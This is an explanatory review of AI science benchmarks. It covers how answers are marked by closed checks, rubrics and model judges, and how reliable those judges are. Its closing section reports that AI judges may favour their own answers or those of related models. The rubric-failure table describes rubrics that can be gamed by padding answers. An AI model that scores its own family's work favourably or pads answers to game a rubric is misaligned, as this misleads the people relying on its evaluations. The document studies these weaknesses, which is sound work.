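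Zhu and colleagues chose closed answers mainly because experts need a lot of time to check a full derivation, and wording and format can sway model judges, especially when a problem is beyond the judges' ability. A program can check closed answers by comparing numbers within a tolerance set by a physicist, simplifying formulas, or running a model's answer as code on test cases.

In the first results, GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the challenges without tools, 10.6% with a code interpreter, and 12.6% with both a code interpreter and web search. Without tools, it solved 15.3% of the checkpoints, or 20.0% when given the correct answers to the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 32.3% on the 70 original challenges and 87.5% on 54 that Ansari and colleagues kept after expert checks and repairs.

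### What closed answers leave out

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller physics benchmark whose marking method restricts its content. It has 57 problems on five levels, from easy undergraduate work to research. A research-level problem is one that could be a nontrivial step in a publication, which is close to a research subtask. Eleven of the problems are at this level, and the best model in February 2025, OpenAI's o1, solved 18% of them on average.

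Every answer in TPBench is a short Python function. A program runs the model's function and the reference function on the same inputs and compares the results, so the arrangement of the formula doesn't matter. The rope-tension answer that PHYBench marked wrong would have passed here. Answers containing tensors, derivatives or integrals are common in theoretical physics, but Chung and colleagues had to leave out problems with such answers because their program could not recognise all the equivalent forms.

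Closed answers also leave out explanation and judgment. A writer could turn the polymer task into a closed question by asking for an energy level in electronvolts, but the number would not show whether the model knew why chemists made the polymer in two stages. The error-detection challenge leaves out whether a code that discards many runs is worth using on a real machine. Wang and colleagues say they gave up fully checkable steps to set more open tasks, including in chemistry and biology. As a result, they needed a rubric for every task and a judge to apply it.

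### LifeSciBench

OpenAI used open answers on a larger scale in LifeSciBench, which it announced on 17 June in *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). The benchmark has 750 biology and drug-development tasks written by 173 scientists. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, required the writers to have a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They also surveyed working scientists about what they do most often and grouped the answers into seven workflows. The table gives a sample task for each workflow except scientific communication, which has a general description instead.

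| Workflow | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence handling | Work out from sequencing data which protein a ring of DNA is designed to produce |
| Analysis | Group regions of a cervical cancer sample by cell type and recommend targeted therapies |
| Design and optimisation | Design the short DNA strands needed to join three fragments in the right order |
| Scientific reasoning | Judge whether three genetic markers are enough to separate neurons in a brain image |
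| Validation and operations | Find the mistakes in a study of ageing in diseased livers |
| Translation | Decide whether experiments in mice support a new antibody for Alzheimer's disease |
| Scientific communication | Summarise or explain findings for a particular audience |

The liver task, for example, tests judgment. A study uses an "epigenetic clock", which estimates biological age from chemical marks on DNA, to compare 80 patients who have NASH, a fatty liver disease, with 40 healthy people. The patients' average estimated age is higher, and the researchers conclude that their livers are ageing faster. The model has to decide whether this conclusion follows.

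The study's interpretation isn't justified, because the clock's developers designed and tested it for blood, not liver, and the study did not adjust for the patients' real ages. If the patients were older than the healthy group, their average clock reading would be higher anyway. The study also spread the two groups unevenly across measurement chips, so a difference between chips could look like an effect of the disease. Scientists routinely review one another's analyses like this, but the prompt lists the steps to check, and its wording, "justified in liver tissue," almost gives away one of the faults.

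The benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty. Some are single questions, such as a count of possible combinations, and 21% of the tasks do not require several steps of reasoning or decision-making. These simpler tasks are close to exercises. Others leave the solver more freedom than FrontierScience does, because Liu and colleagues kept the questions somewhat open-ended to test whether a model knows how much detail a scientist would want. The model cannot ask what the scientist meant, as a human colleague could, and has to answer at once.

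Of 453 reviewers who had not written any of the tasks, 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected real work in the life sciences. However, OpenAI accepted a task only if it had a verifiable answer or if at least 90% of reviewers in the field agreed on one. This makes marking more reliable, but it also excludes questions that divide experts, where good judgment may be most valuable.

Each task has its own list of criteria, about 25 on average, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. Models receive the prompt and any files once and may browse the web. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised OpenAI model, did best of the five tested, earning 57.6% of the points on average but passing only 36.1% of the tasks. The other pass rates were 25.7% for GPT-5.5, 23.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.7% for GPT-5.4 and 13.0% for Grok 4.3. Every model failed the same 171 tasks on every attempt. OpenAI has since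 released GPT-6 Astra, so these scores are probably no longer a good guide to the best models.

The gap between points and passes is partly due to incomplete answers. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. It passed 57.7% of translation tasks, but only about 30% in both analysis and design. Pass rates were 28.1% for tasks with attached files or web links and 45.1% for text-only tasks. These two groups may differ in other ways, but the difference in pass rates suggests that a text-only test like FrontierScience misses some of the hardest work.

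GPT-Rosalind also did poorly on tasks that required precise answers, passing only 14.8% of those that called for a number and 24.0% of those that called for an exact sequence or structure. OpenAI suggests that stricter marking explains part of this, because a small error can fail an otherwise correct answer. But small errors also matter in real research, such as when a scientist orders a DNA strand with one wrong letter.

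### Research or recall?

The FrontierScience instructions allow writers to start from a published paper if they substantially change the question or the answer. The polymer task does not appear to meet this rule. *Maleimide Polyacetylene* (Bergman and Swager, 2025) presents a polymer with the same name, abbreviation, and two-stage synthesis. The paper's abstract describes the electron-attracting groups, the flat chain, the good conductivity, and the control over chain length that comes from making a soluble precursor first.

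A model that remembered this abstract would have an outline for most of its answer. The abstract would help less with the chemical mechanism, because it attributes the conversion to the acidity of certain hydrogen atoms, while the marking criteria expect an explanation based on a complex between the base and the oxidant. Partial memories could also mislead the model, since an earlier conference abstract by Bergman and Swager describes the last step as an elimination rather than an oxidation. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether a particular model saw either text in training.

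Bergman and Swager were doing research when they worked out this synthesis. A model that repeats their explanation from memory can earn full marks without doing the same work. The same task can therefore test reasoning in one model and memory in a later one trained on the paper. Not all recall should count as cheating, though, because scientists rely on published results every day, and a colleague who remembers the right paper is useful.

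Benchmark writers who want to test reasoning can change a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Chung and colleagues asked models to calculate the magnetic properties of a particle that interacts with a second, heavy particle, and added a factor of 1/√2 to the usual interaction. The interaction enters the calculation twice, so the factor should halve the second particle's contribution. A model recalled the standard result and missed the change. In another problem, on a symmetry between types of particle, the reasoning models all reproduced the usual formula and missed a minus sign.

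Newer models are much better at research subtasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems, many of which contributors had adapted from their own recent papers. In one, the solver must redo a calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime for four dimensions. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, including this one, at an average cost of less than three dollars each.

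Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without it. Each agent took the test only once, so a difference of three problems could be chance. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many of the problems depend on published formulas that the prompts do not supply. That does not imply the models had memorised the answers, because the contributors had changed the problems and, as far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers was public.

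Adapting a published calculation is a real part of research, though not a very original one. Supervisors often give such problems to new graduate students, and the results sometimes become papers. Chandra and colleagues think these problems are no longer suitable first projects if the aim is an original result. In their experience, current agents are weaker at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier problem when the first is too hard. They did not measure either ability, and a subtask would measure them poorly because its writer has already chosen the question.

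## Rubrics: how points are assigned to open-ended scientific answers

To mark an open-ended answer, such as an explanation of how chemists made a polymer, an expert lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each entry. This list is called a rubric, and its entries are rubric items. Explanations need a rubric because they can't be matched to a reference answer the way a short answer like 5/12 can.

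### What a rubric contains

The FrontierScience rubric for maleimide polyacetylene, the polymer in the sample chemistry task, has ten items worth one point each. One item covers the polymer's lowest empty energy level, which an added electron would occupy. An answer earns half a point for linking this level's low energy to how readily the polymer accepts electrons, and another half for linking it to the stability of the charged polymer. The item on why chemists use two stages has three parts, worth a third of a point each. An answer needs 7 points to pass.

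Wang and colleagues told their writers to make rubric items independent of one another and objectively assessable. Each item's description must state clearly what earns credit, define its variables and acronyms, and set a specific condition, such as writing a particular equation. Total scores from human and model markers should be within half a point of each other. The tasks should test problem solving, not prose, literature search or knowledge of recent events.

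Rubric items should be independent so that a solver does not lose points more than once for the same mistake. The items in the polymer rubric are not fully independent. One requires the solver to propose a temporary complex between the base and the oxidant, and another requires a description of how this complex activates the polymer. A solver who explains the step in some other way loses both points.

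The model judge is instructed to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even if the rubric seems wrong. This makes marking more consistent, since every answer is marked against the same list, but a correct point that the rubric's writer did not think of earns nothing.

Rubrics were already common in AI testing when FrontierScience appeared. According to *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench (2025) tests health advice in 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. FrontierScience cites HealthBench as a forerunner of its own method. PaperBench (2025) asks agents to replicate AI research papers. Its rubrics, written with the papers' original authors, divide each replication into smaller and smaller weighted requirements, 8,316 across all the papers.

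### Marking a chemistry answer

OpenAI published a second chemistry task with part of its rubric and a marked response. The task is about phthalocyanines, dyes whose molecules are large rings of four similar units joined by four bridging nitrogen atoms, called meso-nitrogens. Chemists usually form the whole ring in one step, so they have little control over the individual bridges. The model must analyse how changes to these nitrogens in a nickel phthalocyanine affect its electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and explain the synthesis that makes the changes possible.

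Much of the expected answer depends on the number of electrons that can move around the ring. A ring with 18 is aromatic, which makes it unusually stable. A ring with 16 is antiaromatic and much more reactive, and one with 17 has an unpaired electron. The published part of the rubric has six items worth one point each. This table paraphrases three of them and gives the marks that OpenAI appears to have awarded.

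| Item | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0 points | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Describes how sulphur compounds called thiolates help to link four units, and how the size of the accompanying metal ion (potassium or caesium against sodium) affects whether the units stay open or close into a ring | Mentions the thiolate method but not what controls the outcome | Describes the process wrongly or omits critical details about control | 0 |
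| Magnetic resonance spectra | Explains the signals of the 16-electron ring by its antiaromatic ring current, contrasts them with the broad signals of the 17-electron ring, and connects both to electronic structure | Identifies basic patterns without a clear connection to ring currents or electronic structure | Misinterprets the data or does not connect it to electronic properties | 0.5 |
| Reactivity | Explains why the 16-electron ring reacts with electron-donating reagents (nucleophiles), gives its reactions with hydroxide and hydrazine, and explains how they relieve its instability | Mentions reactivity with limited analysis of the reactions or what drives them | Analyses reactivity wrongly or does not connect it to antiaromaticity | 0 |

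The synthesis mark is easy to justify because the published part of the response mentions recent methods for changing the bridges but doesn't describe any of them.

On the spectra, the response correctly associates aromatic rings with ring currents and adds that antiaromatic parts can cause "atypical" patterns. It does not describe those patterns or mention rings with 16 or 17 electrons. Half a point seems fair, although the response does mention ring currents and so does not quite fit the description of a half-point answer.

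On reactivity, the response says that electron-rich groups make it easier for nucleophiles to attack the ring. This is generally backwards, because nucleophiles donate electrons and tend to react at electron-poor sites. Zero is a reasonable mark, but a lenient marker could defend 0.5 because the response mentions reactivity and gives a limited analysis.

In all three items, the descriptions for 0.5 and 0 overlap. In the synthesis item, for example, an answer that names the thiolate method without mentioning what controls it fits both descriptions. The rubric has no rule for which level takes priority.

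The six marks add up to 2.5 points. The rest of the rubric is worth 4, so the response can score at most 6.5 and cannot pass. Another half point for reactivity would raise that limit to 7, the passing score. This response would be unlikely to earn all the remaining points, but a half-point grading choice like this could decide whether a stronger response passes.

The response earns its only full point for explaining the limits of the traditional synthesis. The prompt already says that the traditional method joins the units in one step and that control over the meso positions would be an advance, so this point requires little beyond restating the question. The response also claims that electron-donating groups lower the energy of the lowest empty level, when they usually raise it. None of the published items takes off points for such errors, though a rubric could.

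### Reasoning or knowledge of one study

A good chemist could work out much of the phthalocyanine answer from general principles. Once the chemist considers a 16-electron ring, aromaticity theory predicts its unusual magnetic signals. It also suggests that the ring will readily accept two electrons, one at a time, because this takes it through 17 electrons to a stable 18. The published rubric item on electrochemistry gives credit for this second inference.

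However, the prompt does not mention 16 or 17 electrons, only "the relationship between π-electron count and observed properties". The response instead discussed higher counts, in rings with 20 or 22 electrons. This is a sensible reading of the prompt for someone who does not know which molecules the writer had in mind.

Other details are much harder to derive. Thiolates do not appear in the prompt, so a solver has no reason to compare potassium with sodium. A solver could infer from theory that the 16-electron ring is likely to react with nucleophiles, but not that chemists tried hydroxide, which opened the ring, and hydrazine, which expanded it. These details read like the results of one particular study, which models could not look up because they took the test without web access.

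The obvious reply is that researchers are expected to know their field. The prompt asks for the synthetic method and for reactivity, and a specialist in modified phthalocyanines would probably know the main routes and reactions. A solver can also miss some points and still pass. For example, a solver who gets full marks on the four published items that need no experimental details, nothing for the synthesis and half a point for reactivity has 4.5 out of 6, and needs only 2.5 of the remaining 4 points to pass.

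That reply works less well for a specialist who knows a different route to the same molecules. A specialist who described that route would answer the prompt correctly but earn no points for synthesis, because only the thiolate method earns them.

### Points for a result the prompt may not request

This problem is sharper in the sample plasma task. In the prompt as Wang and colleagues print it, the only question is about the waves' frequency, but four of the rubric's ten points are for the condition under which the temperature difference makes waves grow.

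A wave grows when a certain part of the plasma's response, the imaginary part, is negative. With two harmonics, and leaving out a positive factor, this part is

X₁(ω + AΩ) + X₂(ω + 2AΩ),

where X₁ and X₂ are positive and A measures the difference between the two temperatures. It is negative when

A < −(ω/Ω) × (X₁ + X₂)/(X₁ + 2X₂).

The rubric gives 1.5 points for this condition, 0.5 points for recognising that a negative value means growth, and 2 points for the general and simplified forms of the imaginary part. A solver who did everything in the printed prompt perfectly, and nothing more, would get at most 6 points and fail.

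The printed prompt may be incomplete. Its instructions begin with "First", which suggests that another request once followed. If the version given to models includes a question about growth, this objection no longer applies.

Even without such a request, an expert might include the condition. The prompt emphasizes that the electrons have two temperatures, but the difference between them doesn't affect the requested results. A plasma physicist could reasonably wonder why the writer mentioned it, and would know that such differences often make waves grow. However, the prompt specifies waves travelling exactly across the magnetic field. The imaginary part vanishes for those waves, so the condition matters only for waves at a slight angle, and a careful solver could leave it out for a good physical reason.

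### Why explicit items favour long answers

Seven of the ten items in the polymer rubric use the word "explicit" or "explicitly". For example, to get full marks on the choice of catalyst, an answer must explicitly state that molybdenum catalysts react faster than ruthenium ones with this kind of starting material. A chemist writing to a colleague might say only that the strained ring needs a molybdenum catalyst and leave the comparison implied.

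The wording helps markers agree, because they can look for a statement instead of guessing what the solver knew. But it also rewards solvers for saying everything that might be on the list. If a short answer has a 50% chance of including each of ten required statements and a long one has an 80% chance, their expected scores are 5 and 8, even if both solvers understand the chemistry equally well. Extra sentences lose points only if they contradict something that earns points.

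There is no direct evidence for the size of this effect, and Wang and colleagues do not report scores by answer length. Brueckner and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of model judges, and this bias could add to the effect. One simple test would be to have experts shorten high-scoring answers without removing any reasoning, then mark them again.

### Requirements that other points cannot replace

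In FrontierScience, points are interchangeable, so an answer can miss the central result of a task and still pass if it earns enough points elsewhere. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out physics projects and write papers, prevents this. Its rubrics separate "blockers", requirements that a paper must meet to be scientifically valid, from items for quality. A program also checks the numerical results.

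Each quality item i has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 10, and a paper gets a score sᵢ of 0, 1 or 2 for it. If the paper passes the program's checks and every blocker, its final score is

S = 100 × Σwᵢsᵢ / (2Σwᵢ).

Otherwise S is zero.

One task is to find the laser setting at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered to an ordered state. Its quality items include extrapolating from short chains to long ones (weight 8), constructing the mathematical model (8), synthesizing information (5) and using suitable literature (2). Suppose these four were the only items and a paper scored 2, 1, 2 and 0 on them. The weighted sum would be 16 + 8 + 10 + 0 = 34 out of a possible 46, so S would be about 74. If the same paper failed the blocker on the basic theory of such transitions, S would be zero.

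Using blockers is closer to how scientists judge a paper, since good writing cannot make up for an invalid result. It also gives more power to whoever chooses the blockers, because an unnecessary blocker fails the whole paper, while an unnecessary item in FrontierScience might lose an answer one point.

You and colleagues therefore checked their rubrics against the contributors' own papers or manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks. These scored 96.2% on average, which shows that the rubrics rarely require something the original researchers did not do. The rubrics could still be unfair to a good paper that took another approach, because the same people wrote the papers and the rubrics.

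Reviewers also had to confirm that each rubric contained insights that only someone who had done the research would have. This requirement could create the same problem that the phthalocyanine rubric had, but the agents can search the literature, and reviewers checked early attempts for cases where a correct approach had failed.

### One scale for every task

Brueckner and colleagues scored every task in K-Bench on the same eight scales: task fulfilment, scientific accuracy, reasoning, tool use, data handling, quality of the files produced, communication, and honesty about results and limitations. They could not write separate rubric items for each task because they drew the tasks at random from requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service, and these requests had no reference answers.

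Each of the eight scales runs from 0 to 10, with written descriptions at 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits, and 9 or 10 means it is good enough to publish. Judges can mark data handling or file quality as not applicable. They also give an overall score based on what mattered most for the request, rather than averaging the scales.

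This design avoids rewarding one writer's favourite facts. It can also separate good prose from good science, which a single total might not do. All nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22.

The drawback is that judges interpret "minor edits" differently. When three model judges marked the same work, the strictest put 61.1% of its scores below 8, while the most lenient put 38.8% there. A FrontierScience item at least gives two judges the same specific thing to check, such as whether an equation is missing.

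### Marking the steps of a derivation

The steps of a physics derivation depend on one another, so it makes little sense to score them independently. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents each reference solution as a graph, with arrows from each formula to the formulas that follow from it. A solver who writes down a formula in the graph gets credit for it and for every formula needed to derive it. The score is the share of formulas in the graph that receive credit.

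The problem about the Lagrange point L3 can serve as an example. Its solution could have four formulas:

1. the rotation rate, Ω² = G(M₁ + M₂)/R³;
2. the positions of the two masses;
3. the equilibrium equation, which needs both the rotation rate and the positions;
4. the final answer, x = −R(1 + 5α/12).

A solver who writes a correct equilibrium equation but then makes an algebra mistake gets 3/4, even without writing the first two formulas separately. A solver who finds only the positions gets 1/4. A simpler scheme that also credits every earlier item in the list would give this second solver 2/4, including a point for the rotation rate, which the solver never found and did not need.

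Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the only scoring rule that meets their conditions. They require a rule to credit every matched formula and everything that formula depends on, and nothing else, so only one set of formulas can receive credit. The main assumption is that the graph captures the dependencies correctly.

In a problem with one final answer, matching that answer earns full marks, because every formula in the graph must lead to it. A model that remembers the answer 5/12 gets 4/4 without any derivation. The scheme gives partial credit for unfinished or mistaken work, but it does not detect bad reasoning behind a correct result.

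PRISM-Physics also relies on a program to recognise equivalent formulas. The program substitutes known constants, gives random values to all but one variable, solves for the remaining one and compares the solutions. This should work however the formulas are arranged, but the audit by Ansari and colleagues found many grader errors, so the matching often fails in practice.

*PhysElite* grades the steps of the model's own derivation instead of matching them to a reference solution. Graders divide the derivation into steps and give each one 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution has a local slip, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. This is fairer to unexpected methods but harder for the grader, who has to judge the physics of each step without a list of accepted formulas.

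### Nine ways a rubric can fail

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), Aich, Qi and colleagues collected expert criticisms of 85 rubrics and sorted the faults into nine types, which they call the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). Most of the examples below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Vague terms with no standard | 10 points for a summary that is clear and sufficiently detailed |
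| Ungrounded verification | No means of checking a fact | 10 points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one item, with no partial credit | 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | No item for something the prompt requires | No item for the subject line that an email must have |
| Rigid | Stricter than the prompt | Only one software library accepted when others would work |
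| Redundant | The same quality rewarded twice | Separate points for clear writing and clarity of prose |
| Hackable | Full marks available through padding | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | Marks a different task | Points for academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor requirements outweigh the main one | 5 points for a memo's file name and 1 for its recommendation |

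Several of these problems appear in the FrontierScience samples. The polymer items that require a complex between the base and the oxidant look rigid, since the chemists who made the polymer explained the reaction by the acidity of certain hydrogen atoms. The plasma rubric is misaligned if the printed prompt is complete.

Poor weighting is the hardest fault to see, because every item can look sensible on its own. Aich and colleagues tested for it by comparing the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's judgments of which items were essential. If n of N panel members call an item essential, its rating is (n − N/2)/(N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, items with higher ratings tended to carry less weight.

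The panel was five expert roles played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows only that a model disagreed with the experts about what mattered. The rubrics also came from tests of office work and command-line tasks, not natural science.

A second measure from the same study, more directly relevant to FrontierScience, is how much of the total score a response could keep after failing one essential item and satisfying all the others. Aich and colleagues found that, averaged across rubrics, the worst case was 95%. In a rubric of ten one-point items, such a response would keep 90% and pass comfortably, a weakness that blockers are meant to remove.

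### Rubrics written by AI

Writing thousands of rubric items takes experts a long time, so benchmark developers increasingly have models write them. *Learning to judge* (2026) tested whether models could both write criteria and apply them. The criteria were readable and suited to the task, and each model applied its own fairly consistently. Scoring was less reliable for factual or specialist material, which includes most science tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that model-written rubrics vary widely between models and warns against using a single generated rubric to assess every model.

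The choice of rubric items can matter more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared hand-written and AI-written checks on 72 reports, 24 of them correct, about weaknesses planted in test environments. Depending on what the checks asked for, from about 4% to about 96% of the correct reports passed. Changing the judge or how the checks were presented usually moved the result by only a few percentage points.

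The AI-written checks were probably the strict ones. Claude Opus revised its draft after 36 labelled examples showed that advice on fixing the weaknesses was optional. A rubric can therefore fail good work by including a plausible requirement that nobody asked for, like the growth condition in the plasma rubric.

In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts a rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer, and then the task's writer or another expert develops the final criteria. Most tasks have 15 to 40 items, each limited to a single requirement. The model's draft saves experts time, but they still have to catch sensible-looking items that require more than the task does.

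## AI models as judges of scientific answers

For the first FrontierScience-Research results, nine models attempted 60 tasks 30 times each, producing 16,200 long answers to grade against rubrics. At 20 minutes per answer, grading would take one person about three years of full-time work, and few people know both plasma physics and polymer chemistry well enough to do it. OpenAI considered expert grading of every response ideal but impractical at scale, so it designed the rubrics for a model to apply.

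### The FrontierScience-Research judge

The judge is again GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Its prompt describes the job as grading a science exam and includes the problem, the rubric and the attempted answer. The prompt omits the full solution that each task's writer had to submit, so the rubric is the judge's only guide to what is correct. GPT-5 must explain its reasoning on each rubric item, add up the points and end with a line giving the total, such as 2.5 or 8.

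GPT-5 must follow the rubric even where its own assessment contradicts it. This keeps the marking consistent and means the judge does not need to solve the task, since checking whether an answer contains a certain equation is usually easier than deriving it. A judge that relied on its own assessment might also mark down answers from models that are better at the subject than it is.

When a judge follows the rubric, any mistake in the rubric becomes a mistake in the marking. The sample plasma rubric seems to contain one. An item on the nearly cold plasma gives a formula for the wave's frequency in which a square root includes the term 4ω_p⁴/Ω⁴. The algebra gives ω_p⁴/Ω⁴, without the 4, and only that version leads to the standard result ω² = Ω² + ω_p², which another item in the same rubric relies on. A judge that follows the prompt should therefore deny the point to a solver who writes the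 correct formula, though one that checks the algebra might award it.

A single total can also hide mistakes from anyone who sees only that number. Two marking errors can cancel out, and GPT-5 can add up the points incorrectly.

Researchers can test an AI judge by comparing its marks with those of experts, with those of other judges, with its own marks on a second reading of the same answer, and with an independent check of whether the result is right. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

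### Agreement with experts

The instructions to FrontierScience's writers limit the difference between human and model totals to 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues report that the two "did not meaningfully differ", but they don't say how many answers humans marked or how often the totals disagreed. A half-point difference can also change whether an answer passes, since 6.5 is a fail and 7 is a pass.

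Close total scores are weak evidence that a model judge can tell good answers from bad ones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared a model judge with three human evaluators on 60 examples, using the same rubric. The judge's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 points out of 10, but the correlation between them was 0.34. This can happen when most answers deserve similar scores, because even a judge that gave every answer the same mark would be close on average. The human evaluators were two computer scientists with PhDs and a postdoctoral scholar, so specialists might have marked differently.

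Comparing decisions on individual rubric items is more informative than comparing total scores. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, had five physics-trained experts review an automated judge's decisions on single criteria. They agreed with 81.8% of 192 decisions, and with 60 of 79 (75.9%) where the criterion concerned something essential to the task. The researchers chose criteria with important scientific consequences, so agreement on ordinary items may be higher. At 82% agreement, an expert and a judge would disagree on nearly two items in a rubric of ten. If one disagreement favoured the solver and the other did not, the totals could still match.

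You et al. report a more encouraging result for FrontierPhysics, a benchmark in which agents write physics papers. Physicists reviewed all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found nine that had wrongly failed. Eight of these failures came from the task's design, and only one from the judge's marking, because text recognition had dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy. The physicists found no wrongful passes, but they may have looked less hard for these because the reports they started from were mainly meant to explain failures.

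Giving a model judge a rubric seems to bring its grades closer to an expert's. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a rubric raised the judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. Trained human graders still agreed with the lead expert much more closely, with a correlation of 0.965.

Humans do not always agree this well. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label the outcomes of research questions in astronomy. A non-expert and a professional annotation team reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so there was no reliable human standard for the models to match. The paper recommends using fewer labels, setting conditions that a marker can check, and testing human agreement before scoring an AI judge. FrontierScience's rubrics do set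 checkable conditions, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often two experts would give the same total.

### Repeated marking and other judges

A model may mark the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write follow-ups to published papers and used GPT-6 Astra to judge them. The benchmark averages four runs of the judge on each item. This matters because a paper must satisfy every item to pass, so a single unstable verdict can change the outcome.

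Different models can agree closely when they share a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.923, where 1 is perfect, for panels of two judges and 0.922 for a panel of six, so the extra judges added expense without improving reliability. The worst pair still reached 0.869. On K-Bench, where judges had general scales instead of a task-specific rubric, the strictest and most lenient judges differed much more.

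No human marked the answers in that study, however, and models can agree with one another without being right. In the astronomy test, two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 questions, with a kappa of 0.60. Their agreement was more than three times the agreement between the humans. Testing the judges only against each other would have made them look fairly reliable.

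Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compared judges on a larger scale in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*. Their benchmark, SpatialBench-Long, asks agents to draw conclusions from data on which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. Two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models used rubrics to score 792 runs. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.93, and their scores for the same run differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. That is about 0.6 points on a ten-point rubric, slightly more than FrontierScience's limit for humans and models.

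Scores varied less between judges than between repeated attempts by the same agent. The standard deviation was 5.3 points when different judges scored one run, and 8.7 points when the same agent attempted the same task several times.

### Checks against known results

SpatialBench-Long also has a program that checks each agent's final conclusion against a fixed answer, and the judges' scores do not affect this check. Only 47 of the 792 runs passed. Passing runs earned an average of 72.2% of the rubric points, compared with 45.8% for failing runs, and the correlation between rubric score and passing was 0.24.

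That correlation understates how well the judges did. When only 6% of runs pass, even a judge that ranked every passing run above every failing one would reach a correlation of only about 0.5, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A fairer measure is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing one. This was 79%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

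Even so, a high rubric score was poor evidence of a correct conclusion. Only 34.2% of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed. The judges may still have been right about the others, because an agent can choose the right comparison, process the data properly and then get the last decision wrong. The program may also reject valid conclusions that the benchmark's writers did not expect. Diks and colleagues therefore use rubric scores to diagnose where agents went wrong, and count only the program's result towards the benchmark score.

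Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested the judge more directly. He constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements, and decided in advance which statements each answer would contain. He replaced many of the missing statements with decoys, sentences on the same subject that said something different. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then marked each statement as present or absent.

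In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. One question asked how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The answer contained a decoy claiming that evaporation releases heat into the interior, and the judge correctly refused credit. But it gave credit for the statement that the liquid passes through an expansion valve, although the answer mentioned expansion but no valve. The judge may have inferred the valve.

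Such leniency matters most just below the pass mark. Suppose an answer contains six of ten required statements and needs seven to pass. If the judge has a 10.4% chance of accepting each of the four missing statements, independently of the others, the answer has a 36% chance of passing. An answer with five has a 9% chance. An answer that contains seven would almost never fail. The errors would therefore raise models' scores, especially for models that often fall just short of passing.

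The judge made the right pass or fail decision at this mark for 91.7% of the 180 answers. Counting the 30 unusable outputs as errors lowers the figure to 78.6%. Three of the 13 remaining questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. Rewriting a few questions could probably remove many such errors.

These rates do not transfer directly to FrontierScience. GPT-5 at high effort is a stronger judge, but its task is harder because Zhu's answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, whereas a real solver can phrase the same point in many ways and may get it half right. The test does show that a judge can have a strong bias in one direction, which OpenAI's limit on differences in totals might not reveal if humans checked only a few answers. Repeating the marking would not necessarily reveal it either, since Zhu's judge gave identical scores both times in an earlier pilot with 20 answers.

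Some researchers estimate a judge's reliability from how consistently the items in a rubric rank the answers, because this requires no known correct marks. Zhu calculated one such statistic and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts, which included mistakes, and 0.523 from the correct verdicts. In simulations with the error rate fixed at the judge's, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires some answers whose correct marks are known.

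### Favouritism

GPT-5 marked answers from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as well as from Claude, Gemini and Grok models. This could bias the scores, because there is good evidence that many AI judges favor their own answers or those of related models.

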